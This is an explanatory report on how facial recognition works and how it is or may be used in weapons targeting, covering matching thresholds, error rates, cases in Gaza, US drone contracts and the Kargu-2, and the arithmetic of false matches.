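# Algorithmic errors and cybersecurity threats to facial recognition used in weapons systems

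## How face recognition works and where it enters a weapon

Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with images of known people. Phones, border gates and police forces routinely use it, and so do armed forces. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) mention the search for hostages in Gaza and the identification of prisoners and the dead in Ukraine. Facial recognition can also help decide whom to kill. The software may identify a person to an officer, who then orders the strike, or a match may trigger the weapon directly. It is unclear how far any military has adopted either method. Rosenzweig and Pacholska concluded that facial recognition did not yet appear to be widely used for targeting, but they expected it to be soon because some states already owned drones equipped with it.

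A weapon that uses face recognition can kill the wrong person in several ways. The algorithm may fail to tell two people apart. A part of the system unrelated to face recognition may break. An enemy may wear a disguise, corrupt the software or break into the computer that holds the list of wanted people. In a hypothetical case, an armed drone is sent to find one named man in a crowded market, and its operators have only a photograph of him.

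### From a photograph to a match

Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues built the earliest system in the mid-1960s. A person marked landmarks on each photograph by hand, and a computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. The US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) traces the modern method to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on photographs of 4,030 people. Over the following decade, most suppliers replaced their hand-designed measurements with trained neural networks. Their products differ in detail, but nearly all follow the same steps.

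The software first runs a detector, which scans each video frame and draws a box around each face it finds. A drone's camera may take in two hundred people at a market, but the detector draws no box around those who look down, stand behind an awning or are too far away, so the later steps don't process them.

The software next aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. The aligned image is small, often 112 by 112 pixels. The National Academies point out that hair and skin pores disappear at that size, and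 that algorithms typically do not use the scars and moles that let a human examiner tell identical twins apart.

A neural network then turns the square into a face template, a list of numbers used to compare faces. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes of about 2 million pixel values for a surveillance scene, 12,544 pixels for the crop and 512 numbers for the template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They adjust it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones, whatever the light, angle or expression. Nobody specifies what each number should measure, and a person cannot learn anything about the face by reading them.

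Computing a good template is the hard part. Comparing two of them takes one line of arithmetic, and a common choice is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the templates when one treats them as arrows in space:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying the lists a and b number by number and adding up the products gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity score is a · b divided by |a| × |b|. With a and b as arrows, the score is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is greater than a right angle.

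In a simplified example with three-number templates, the wanted man's template is (1, 2, 2). The drone's camera picks up three faces, with templates (2, 1, 2), (2, 2, −1) and (2, −2, 1). All four templates have length 3. For the first face, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by the product of the two lengths gives a score of 8/9, or 0.89. The second face scores 4/9, or 0.44, and the third scores 0.

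In the last step, the system compares each score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first face matches, but lowering it to 0.4 makes the second face match too.

Thresholds do not carry over from one system to another. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes a city surveillance system with a threshold of 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes software that finds missing people at mass gatherings and uses a threshold of 0.72, even though both systems use the same type of network and the same cosine formula. The builders of the second system chose their threshold using just 200 test pairs. At that setting, 7% of the declared matches were wrong, and the software missed 19% of the true ones. Those error rates may be acceptable in a search for a lost child, since a wrong alert delays some bystanders by a few minutes.

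### The threshold and the two errors

Face recognition does two jobs. In verification (1:1), the software compares a face with the template of one named person, as when a phone unlocks. In identification (1:N), it compares a face with the templates of all N people on a list. The technical literature calls this list a gallery or watchlist, and in a weapon it is the target list.

The drone over the market carries one template, so each comparison it makes is a verification. Rosenzweig and Pacholska treat missions of this kind as "authentication", their word for verification. Phones and passport gates also verify faces, but a traveller at a gate claims to be the passport's owner and looks into the camera. Nobody in the market claims to be the wanted man, so the software has to compare every face the detector finds with the template. Comparing two hundred faces with one template gives as many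 chances of a mistake as searching for one face in a list of two hundred.

A false match occurs when the software matches images of two different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. A false non-match occurs when the software fails to match two images of the same person because their score is below the threshold. For searches against a list, engineers also use the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match.

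No threshold avoids both errors completely. Suppose engineers score many thousands of pairs of photographs. Pairs that show different people score around 0, pairs that show the same person score around 0.5, and each group forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. (These figures are invented, and real curves differ between developers.) The upper tail of the first curve overlaps the lower tail of the second, so any threshold will accept some pairs that show different people, reject some that show the same person, or do both.

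| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% (1 in 32,000) | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes false matches about 700 times rarer, but the drone now fails to recognize its target about one time in six. Only a better model or better images can move the same-person and different-person scores further apart, and poor images bring them closer together. If blur over the market lowers the average same-person score to 0.35, a drone using a threshold of 0.4 fails to recognize the target 69% of the time. His pursuers then have a reason to lower the threshold, which increases every bystander's risk of a false match.

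The owner of a system sets its threshold, often on the supplier's advice, and ought to weigh the consequences of each kind of error. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, Amazon replied that the group had used a threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 95% for law enforcement. Rosenzweig and Pacholska knew of no unclassified information on the thresholds armed forces use on the battlefield.

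Percentages like Amazon's are easily misread as the probability that a match is correct. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe a threshold as returning a match only at, for example, "99% certainty". The National Academies are right to reject that interpretation outright. Developers put scores on whatever scale they like, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs what a score means. A score of 0.99 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the man in the market is the man in the photograph. That chance also depends on whether the man in the photograph is there at all and on how many other people the camera has captured.

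Testers deal with the problem by fixing one error rate and measuring the other. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that in the ongoing test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, with the false match rate fixed at one in a million. That ranked it 112th among more than 350 entries.

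A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report on NIST's tests, note that low scores come both from different faces and from poor images of the same face, and that developers do not design these algorithms to rule a person out. Sometimes there is no score because the camera failed to capture the face or the software could not extract a template from it. A drone may therefore report no match even when the person it is searching for is in the frame.

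### Finding, classifying and recognising

A weapon with a camera can detect people by locating a human body or face in the image. It can also classify a person, for example as armed, as a soldier or as an adult. Face recognition is a separate task that identifies the individual by comparing their face with a stored template.

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, found no universally accepted definition of the term and cites a government audit that counted all three abilities as facial recognition. The National Academies exclude classification, and give the 2018 study *Gender Shades* as an example of the confusion that including it causes. *Gender Shades* found that commercial software misclassified up to 35% of African women as men. The software it tested guesses gender and does not compare templates, but many people took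 the result as a finding about face recognition. Similarly, an error rate for spotting rifles does not show how often a drone will confuse two men.

Many attacks do not need face recognition. Rosenzweig and Pacholska observe that in a conventional war between states, a soldier's uniform makes him a lawful target and his name is irrelevant. Face recognition becomes useful when an attacker is targeting a particular person, or when the enemy wears no uniform and the attacker knows its members from intelligence files.

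### Three places in the use of force

Militaries can use face recognition long before a drone takes off, when analysts build the list of people to attack. *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (Zwanenburg, 2026) describes how militaries enrol people by capturing their faces or fingerprints, sometimes from a distance, then store the data, match new samples against it and share it with other units and allied states. Rosenzweig and Pacholska quote a 2014 US Army handbook on Afghanistan that called for biometrics to be "fully embedded into the targeting process".

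Suppose an analyst wants to identify a gunman in a video of an ambush. Investigators usually run this kind of search without a threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces in the database, say the top fifty, and a human chooses among them. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive identification rate is then 100%, because the analyst gets fifty lookalikes even if the gunman is not in the database. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later. If the analyst puts an innocent man's photograph on the target list, the drone may correctly match him to the photograph and kill him, and the analyst's error will not show in the match scores.

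The second place face recognition enters is just before a strike. Rosenzweig and Pacholska sketch a mission in which a drone scans an area and confirms that a person is the target, and the commander of a ground unit then orders the attack. The software here is part of a decision-support system, which recommends targets to people who decide whether to attack. This arrangement protects bystanders only if those people check the result. If the unit acts on the match at once, Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no legal difference between this mission and one in which the machine attacks by itself.

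The third place where face recognition enters a weapon is the fully automatic mission. In their sketch, an armed drone has orders to kill a particular woman when she is alone in a secluded location, and it attacks as soon as the software confirms her identity, without a human checking the match. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Whether it covers the drone in the sketch is debatable, since a human chose the target and the software only identifies her. The term is also disputed inside the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

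### Error, failure and attack

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its glossary, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review, groups human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming and spoofing under the term "failure". This broad definition suits a rule about responsibility, which should apply whatever the cause, but anyone trying to prevent a wrong strike has to distinguish between the causes because they need different remedies.

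An error, in the narrow sense, happens when the face matcher runs as its developers built it but gives the wrong answer, as when a stranger scores 0.41 against a match threshold of 0.4. In a system failure, the fault lies outside the matcher. For example, the matcher identifies the right man, but the tracking software loses him behind a truck and locks on to a different person who comes out the other side. An attack is deliberate interference, such as someone using a stolen password to get into the system. Better training data may fix errors in the matcher, but it won't prevent that kind of attack.

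The outcomes also fall into two groups. Evasion is an attack that stops the system from recognising a person on the list, as when a wanted man wears a mask and the drone returns without attacking. Redirection is any error or attack that makes the weapon select someone its operators did not choose. NIST similarly distinguishes evasion, trying not to look like oneself, from impersonation, trying to look like another specific person, and Kilany and Mahfouz separate obfuscation from impersonation. Redirection is broader than impersonation because it also covers chance matches, such as the stranger who scores 0.41.

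Attackers' motives are also different in war. At a bank or a border, an impostor benefits from passing as someone else. Hardly anyone wants to be mistaken for a drone's target, so an enemy who wants to redirect the weapon must make the system identify another person as the target, probably without that person's knowledge, for instance by swapping the photograph on the target list. Evasion is much easier and has a more obvious motive, since it protects the wanted man. On its own it harms no bystander, although repeated successful disguises could lead the drone's operators to accept weaker matches.

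## Which weapons and targeting operations use face recognition

There is no confirmed evidence in the best-known cases that a weapon fired because software matched a face. Israeli soldiers in Gaza have used face recognition to pick people out of crowds and detain them. American forces have captured or killed people they identified through biometrics (measurements of the body), but the published total doesn't separate face matches from fingerprints, irises and other evidence. The US Air Force has paid a company to put face recognition on small drones, and a Turkish manufacturer has advertised it on an attack drone. Nobody has shown publicly that either type of drone has used it to choose a target.

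| Case | Role of face recognition | Who says so | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US operations, 2008 to 2017 | One of several biometrics | Government auditors | 1,700 people captured or killed, by all methods together |
| Gaza, from late 2023 | Finding wanted people at checkpoints and in footage | Anonymous Israeli officers | Hundreds of people picked out, some of them wrongly |
| SAFR software, US Air Force, 2020 to 2022 | Recognising faces from drones, robots and base cameras | Contract records and the supplier | Drone contract completed, later use unclear |
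| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | A feature advertised in 2019 | The manufacturer's chief executive | Drone used in Libya, no evidence that it matched faces |

### The American count

According to *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Department of Defense had used "biometric and forensic capabilities" to capture or kill 1,700 people since 2008. The department had also turned 92,000 people away from military bases and placed 213,000 on a biometric watchlist.

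GAO did not say how many of the 1,700 died, or how many the military had recognised by face. Its definition of biometrics also includes fingerprints, iris scans and voices, and forensics adds DNA and the fingerprints people leave on objects. Soldiers often collected several of these at once. The Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit, a handheld device, recorded a person's fingerprints, irises and face. The military's central database then compared new records with old ones and reported whether they matched. In 2016 an answer took between five minutes and four hours, depending on the request's priority.

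Face recognition may have mattered little in many of these cases. For example, a laboratory might find a fingerprint on a bomb and match it to a man whom soldiers had enrolled at a checkpoint the year before. The fingerprint would make him a suspect, and the checkpoint photograph would only help a patrol or drone crew find him. GAO mentions forensic work that links people to explosives and firearms, but does not break the cases down by method.

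Later use of the number has made it look more specific than it is. Kelley Sayler's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites GAO for the 1,700 but attributes them to "biometric technologies", without the word "forensic". Quoting the figure in a discussion of face recognition then makes it look narrower still.

Being on the watchlist seldom led to capture or death. Even if all 1,700 people captured or killed were on it, they made up less than 1% of those the military had added. In June 2016 the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, found that a newer Army matching system for US Central Command returned inconsistent answers because of problems synchronising data. GAO reported this finding without checking it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the military's biometric devices also lacked encryption.

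### Checkpoints in Gaza

The clearest evidence of face recognition being used in war comes from Gaza. The main account, The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), draws on Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers who spoke anonymously. Three of them said they spoke because they thought the programme misused time and resources. The army declined to discuss its activity in Gaza.

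Israel's face recognition programme in Gaza grew out of its response to Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, searched security-camera footage and Hamas's own videos to identify the people who had crossed the border. Officers then brought in Corsight, a Tel Aviv company, to build the system. They first used it to look for hostages, but once the ground offensive started, they increasingly searched for people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers took cameras running the software into Gaza and set up more at checkpoints on the roads Palestinians were using to flee the fighting.

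Corsight advertises that its software needs less than half of a face to identify someone, and its president wrote that it could handle darkness, poor images and extreme angles, "even from drones". But an officer in Unit 8200, which used the software, said that it struggled when footage was grainy or something obscured the face. It also could not always identify Israelis killed on 7 October whose faces had injuries.

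Officers therefore added Google Photos, a free service for storing and sorting pictures. It groups photographs of similar faces, and the user can name each group. The Israelis uploaded a database of people they already knew about, then used the search function to identify people. One officer considered it better than other technology when only a small part of a face was visible, but the military kept Corsight because it could be customised. A Google spokesman said the product "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This is true of any face matcher, because whoever compiles the list supplies the names.

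The New York Times reported that the two tools together could pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage, but it gave no error rate for either. One officer said the technology had sometimes flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. These may have been false matches, or correct matches to people who did not belong on the wanted list.

The poet Mosab Abu Toha seems to have been detained because of an error in a list of wanted people. On 19 November 2023, he and his family were walking through a checkpoint on Gaza's central highway, hoping to reach Egypt. Soldiers told him to step out of the crowd and half an hour later called him by his full legal name, although he had shown no identification. Israeli intelligence officials told the newspaper that cameras had scanned his face and a program had then found him on the list. Someone in Beit Lahia, where he lived, had named him as a Hamas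 operative. His file held no specific intelligence to explain the claim, and he denies any connection. He said that his captors beat and interrogated him for two days, and that soldiers called it a "mistake" when they released him.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists his detention among the system's alleged misidentifications. But if the officials' account is right, the software identified him correctly, and a more accurate system would also have led to his being stopped. His entry on the list was not an isolated case. Officers described asking prisoners to name people in their communities whom they believed to be in Hamas, and then searching for those people. One officer said the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad.

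It is not known whether any face match in Gaza led to a strike. One officer told The New York Times that Unit 8200 had orders to create a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part in the October attack. The newspaper mentions the order in its account of the search through footage, before Corsight comes into the story. The Intercept's *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* presents Google Photos as having helped to make the list and credits the Times for this, but the Times article does not make that connection directly. The aims that officers gave for the programme in Gaza were to find hostages and to find Hamas fighters whom soldiers could detain for questioning. Face matches may well have contributed names to lists that others used for strikes, but neither article documents a case. (Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly rated residents of Gaza by how likely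 they were to be militants, did a different job.)

A United Nations report of 23 November 2023 separately supports the existence of the checkpoints. It described displaced Palestinians having to show their IDs and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan", as quoted in a later article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. The UN published the report four days after Abu Toha's detention and four months before the newspaper's account. However, observers who see a camera at a checkpoint still have to guess what software it uses.

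### SAFR on American drones and robots

Records are better in the United States, but they end before any use of the software. RealNetworks, a Seattle company, makes the face recognition software SAFR. Between 2020 and 2022 it worked on at least four Air Force contracts under a programme that funds research by small businesses.

RealNetworks (2020) announced that the two earliest contracts, worth about $950,000 each, would adapt SAFR for perimeter security and secure access at bases. A public record of one of them, inknowvation's *Consolidating Face Recognition Intelligence across UAS, Body-Worn, and Fixed Video Cameras*, describes a single system linking drones, guards' body cameras and fixed cameras, which would compare faces with large stored sets in real time and alert the guards. RealNetworks (2021) announced a third contract, without giving its value, to run SAFR on a ground robot that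 patrols a perimeter and detects unauthorised people. The robot could also search for survivors in a collapsed building by detecting their bodies, without needing to identify them.

The fourth contract attracted the most attention. HigherGov's *Implement Face Recognition on Autonomous sUAS for Identification and Intelligence-Gathering*, an entry in a database of government contracts, lists its value as $729,056 and its term as October 2021 to December 2022. RealNetworks was to adapt SAFR to an autonomous small drone (sUAS) for "special ops, ISR, and other expeditionary use-cases" (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The software had to work with poor or intermittent communications and give useful information to remote human operators. The company also wrote that the work would "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot".

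People cite the contract in debates about autonomous weapons because of that last phrase. It could mean an attack, but it could equally mean that the drone follows a person or moves closer for a better picture. The contract summary does not mention a weapon. Special operations forces kill people, so the plausible danger is that an unarmed drone confirms a man's identity and someone else attacks him based on that identification. This is an inference from the customer and the wording, since no public document describes such a mission.

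The contract record lists the work as complete and the money as fully committed, but does not describe what the Air Force received. Jeffrey, in *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet*, wrote that RealNetworks had fulfilled the contract by the end of 2022. His headline and Gizmodo's, *Yikes, the U.S. Is Now Using Facial Recognition Rigged Drones*, imply that the technology is already in use, but a completed research contract does not show that any unit is flying drones with it. Gizmodo also cites New Scientist, which found the contract, as saying that small drones of this type do not usually carry weapons. According to Jeffrey, the Air Force says that it does not fly drones without human supervision and that operators can order one to stand down at any time.

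RealNetworks still sells SAFR for this purpose. On a page for makers of tactical drones and ground robots, the company advertises recognition from 1 kilometre away, with as few as 50 pixels per face and with the camera looking up or down at the face at an angle of up to 45 degrees. The software takes up less than 25 megabytes and can run on the drone without a connection.

Even if these claims all hold, they tightly limit where a drone can fly and how much it can search. To stay within the 45-degree limit for someone looking straight ahead, a drone 100 metres up must be at least 100 metres away horizontally, and it must rely on people happening to face it. The pixel count is a bigger constraint. If a face is about 15 centimetres wide and needs 50 pixels, a high-definition frame 1,920 pixels wide can cover a strip less than 6 metres wide. A longer lens lets the drone stay further away but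 does not widen the strip. To search a market, the drone would have to sweep back and forth while people turned away and walked out of the picture, so the method suits searches in which the target's rough location is already known.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The weapon people most often cite as using face recognition is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish state-owned defence company STM. It is a loitering munition, meaning it flies around an area until it has a target, then dives at the target and explodes.

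The link between the Kargu drone and facial recognition goes back to a September 2019 interview in the newspaper Hürriyet. *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (Daily Sabah, 2019) reports that STM's head, Murat İkinci, told the newspaper that all the drones in a Kargu squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition systems. Turkish Minute, relaying a Forbes report on a Turkish order for 500 of the drones, added that this suggested the drone could seek out specific individuals.

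İkinci's statement is a sales claim and should be treated with caution. Daily Sabah reported no test of the feature. The same article says 30 of these drones could destroy an entire brigade and a warship, and that each weighs under 70 kilograms, roughly ten times the 15 pounds reported in Turkish Minute. A drone might also carry face recognition software only to help its operator check a face on the screen, not to choose whom to attack.

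The drone became famous two years later through a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that as Khalifa Haftar's forces retreated from an offensive by Libya's Turkish-backed government, they were hunted down by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

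This passage does not show that the Kargu-2 matched anyone's face. In it, the panel does not mention faces, photographs or a list of wanted people. The targets were supply convoys and retreating soldiers, which an attacker can pick out without knowing anyone's identity.

The panel's use of "or" also means that the attacks may have come from larger, remotely piloted aircraft. The panel described how the autonomous weapons were programmed but did not say that the weapons attacked without an operator in these attacks. It gave no date for the attacks. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) places the drone's likely use in March 2020, when the offensive began, whereas the panel's table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of Kargu-2s.

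The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for students of the law of war, reprints an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent recognized that the panel had not reported deaths from unsupervised robots, but he took its mention of "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the panel's report, the phrase directly follows a reference to Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to describe losses of those systems.

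Experts Vincent interviewed disagreed about the most likely reading. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that the government side was also firing howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's caution seems right, mainly because, as Kallenborn himself noted, a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. Wreckage or a video of the dive would not settle the matter, so an investigator would need the drone's software settings or logs.

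Turkish officials and the drone's manufacturer, STM, denied that it had attacked by itself. STM's new chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by the EurAsian Times (2021). Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had been used in combat in Libya several times, but flew autonomously only to the target area, where operators on the ground took over. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the allegation, but acknowledged in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the capability was technically achievable.

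All these people had an interest in the answer, not least because the UN panel had named Turkey as responsible for sending the drones to Libya in breach of the embargo. Güleryüz did, however, describe the company's software at the time, saying that STM used autonomy for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, which is classification. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, likewise wrote in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the drone selects human targets by classifying objects. The claim that the Kargu-2 recognises faces therefore still rests on what İkinci told a newspaper in 2019.

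### Weapons that look for a type of target

Recent demonstrations of the drone also involve distinguishing between types of target. At an arms fair in Istanbul, STM (2025) showed a video in which six Kargus took off together and detected a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel. The swarm then split up by itself, and three drones with anti-personnel warheads dived at the people while three with armour-piercing warheads dived at the vehicle. The drones only had to tell people from a vehicle to divide the targets this way.

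Older autonomous weapons, such as Israel's Harpy from the 1980s, were simpler still. The Harpy circles for up to nine hours and dives at anything emitting the radar signal of an air-defence system. Kallenborn told Vincent that a child in the street will not be carrying a high-powered radar, but a camera-based system might mistake the child for a soldier. Nasu gives the similar example of a farmer who holds a rifle to defend his land. These mistakes can kill civilians, but they are classification errors rather than false matches.

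In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross described autonomous weapons in general as working from a "target profile", a rough description of a type of target. It said that the user chooses neither the specific target nor the exact time and place of the attack. Face recognition fits this description only in part, because the people who load one man's face template have chosen a specific target, although the system still determines when and where it has found him. This makes targeting more precise when the match is right, but the victim of a wrong match may be an ordinary bystander who has no weapon or uniform and is suspected only because of his face.

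In her April 2026 briefing for the Congressional Research Service, Sayler discusses such a weapon only as a possibility. She writes that an autonomous weapon could carry a database of biometric identifiers for people commanders had approved as targets, and could find and attack those people by itself. The database could hold identifiers other than faces. The Department of Defense is exploring laser techniques that could identify a person from about 200 metres, as well as software for recognising people in low light. The United States is not publicly known to possess lethal autonomous weapons, but it does not prohibit developing them or giving them biometric target lists. Manufacturers in China and Russia have said they are developing autonomous systems, which Sayler notes could include biometric features.

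She says such a weapon appeals to militaries because it could operate where communications are poor or the enemy has cut them off. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported such a case, in which jamming had neutralised the combat and surveillance drones on Haftar's side. A drone with its target list on board could keep operating despite the jamming, but its operators could not check the match before it attacked or call the drone back if it had picked the wrong man.

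## How false matches arise and how often to expect them

A drone that is set to attack when it finds a match, and has lost contact with its operators, will strike a bystander whose similarity score passes the threshold. How often that happens depends partly on the software, and just as much on how many people the camera sees, how many are on the target list and whether the target is present. Even with the same false match rate, 99% of a weapon's alerts may be right in one setting and 8% in another.

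### Why different people get similar templates

The most obvious cause of a false match is that two people look alike. For a 2021 update of their NIST report, Grother and colleagues tested the extreme case, twins. They added a photograph of one twin to a list of 640,000 mugshots, then searched the list with photographs of both twins. The twin on the list generally scored higher than the sibling, but the sibling very often passed the threshold for a match too, even when it was set so strictly that only one in a thousand searches for unlisted people returned a match. The software correctly rejected most twins of different sexes and some fraternal twins of the same sex.

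Twins and other siblings cause false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on NIST's tests, estimates that 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. Fraternal twins are somewhat more common in West Africa, and both kinds are much rarer in East Asia. The talk cites Apple, which gives a false match rate of about one in a million for its phones' face lock but warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

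Operators send a weapon to the target's house, his village or a family wedding, where the people most likely to resemble him are. Relatives are therefore a bigger part of the false match problem than when a system scans random strangers, where they are only a small part. NIST picked the unlisted people in its main mugshot test at random, so its error rates do not measure how often a search near the target's family would produce false matches.

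Unrelated people can also get similar templates, because a network learns only the distinctions that its training rewards. A network trained on photographs of ten thousand people can tell them apart by fairly coarse differences. That training doesn't force it to separate two other people who differ only in finer details, such as the exact shape of the eyelids, so it may give them nearly the same template. If the training photographs include few faces of a certain kind, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell those faces apart, which is one reason error rates differ between groups.

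Some apparent false matches result from mistakes in the list. NIST found people in its mugshot collection whom the police had filed under two identities. When the software matches such a person to his other record, NIST counts an error, although both records show the same man. A target list could contain the same mistake if two informants gave one man different names. An alert would then identify his face correctly but give the wrong name, which could mislead an officer who checked that name against other intelligence.

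### From one comparison to a whole list

The false match rate (FMR) describes a single comparison between two people. To find the risk in a search, suppose that a passer-by is not on the target list and that the software compares him with all N people who are. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N avoid one is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the chance that the search returns at least one false match, is whatever remains:

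FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is very close to a simpler expression:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

With an FMR of one in a million and 1,000 people on the list, the full formula gives 0.09995% and the simpler one gives 0.1%. The results diverge for long lists, and with a million people the full formula gives 63% while the simpler one gives 100%.

Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats and uses software with an FMR of one in a million. Each visitor who is not on the list has a one in 2,000 chance of matching someone who is. If 10,000 such people visit in a day, the casino should expect five false alerts. That is probably tolerable for a casino, where a guard can check each match in person.

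The derivation assumes that comparisons are independent, meaning that matching one person on the list makes a passer-by neither more nor less likely to match the next. It also assumes that every comparison has the same FMR. Real faces satisfy neither condition. The software compares the same face with every entry, so a passer-by whose features are typical of the region may match several people on the list, while a man with an unusual face matches nobody.

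This clustering concentrates false matches on fewer people without changing the average number, which is still N × FMR per search. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how many passers-by will trigger an alert, but it badly underestimates the risk for a few people. A man whose identical twin is on the list, for example, may trigger an alert every time he walks past the camera.

Some products depart from the formula for a different reason. Grother says that in some algorithms the FPIR stays roughly constant as the list grows. The 2021 update by Grother and colleagues explains that developers can make the software adjust its scores to the size of the list. An army that buys such a product cannot calculate its FPIR from the FMR and would have to test it with a list of the size it plans to use.

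### The Congress test of 2018

The formula also gives the FMR when the FPIR is known. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software matched 28 members to photographs of other people, an FPIR of 5.2%. Solving the formula for the FMR gives about one false match in 465,000 comparisons. The FPIR was so much higher mainly because the software compared each member with 25,000 photographs.

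Amazon reasonably objected that the group had set the threshold too low for police work. A higher threshold would have removed at least some of the 28 false matches. The test could not measure how many people in the arrest photographs the software would then have missed, because none of the politicians tested were in those photographs. Amazon's 2018 software is now mainly of historical interest.

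### What share of alerts are right

An operator who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that the software has found the right person. The FMR is instead the probability that the software reports a match when it compares two different people. Working out the probability the operator needs also requires the base rate, which is the share of targets among the people scanned.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an army has a target list of 1,000 people and puts a camera on a road that 10,000 people use in a day. The software has an FMR of one in a million, and it recognises a person on the list with probability 0.9. One such person walks past. Everyone else is compared with all 1,000 entries, which gives an FPIR of about one in 1,000 and produces about 10 false alerts. The army should therefore expect 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about 8% of alerts (0.9 / 10.9) would be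 correct despite the low FMR.

In general, with p for the probability that the target is present, h for the probability that the software recognises him if he is, and M for the number of bystanders:

share of alerts that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + M × FPIR)

A weapon searching for one named man has a list of one, so its FPIR equals its FMR. If he is certainly among the 10,000 people, the army should expect 0.9 correct alerts and 0.01 false ones, which means about 99% of alerts are correct. This is the best case for using face recognition in a weapon, and it depends on the FMR staying at one in a million and on the man being there. The last two rows of the table relax these assumptions one at a time.

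| People on the list | FMR | Chance that the target is present | Correct alerts expected | False alerts expected | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |

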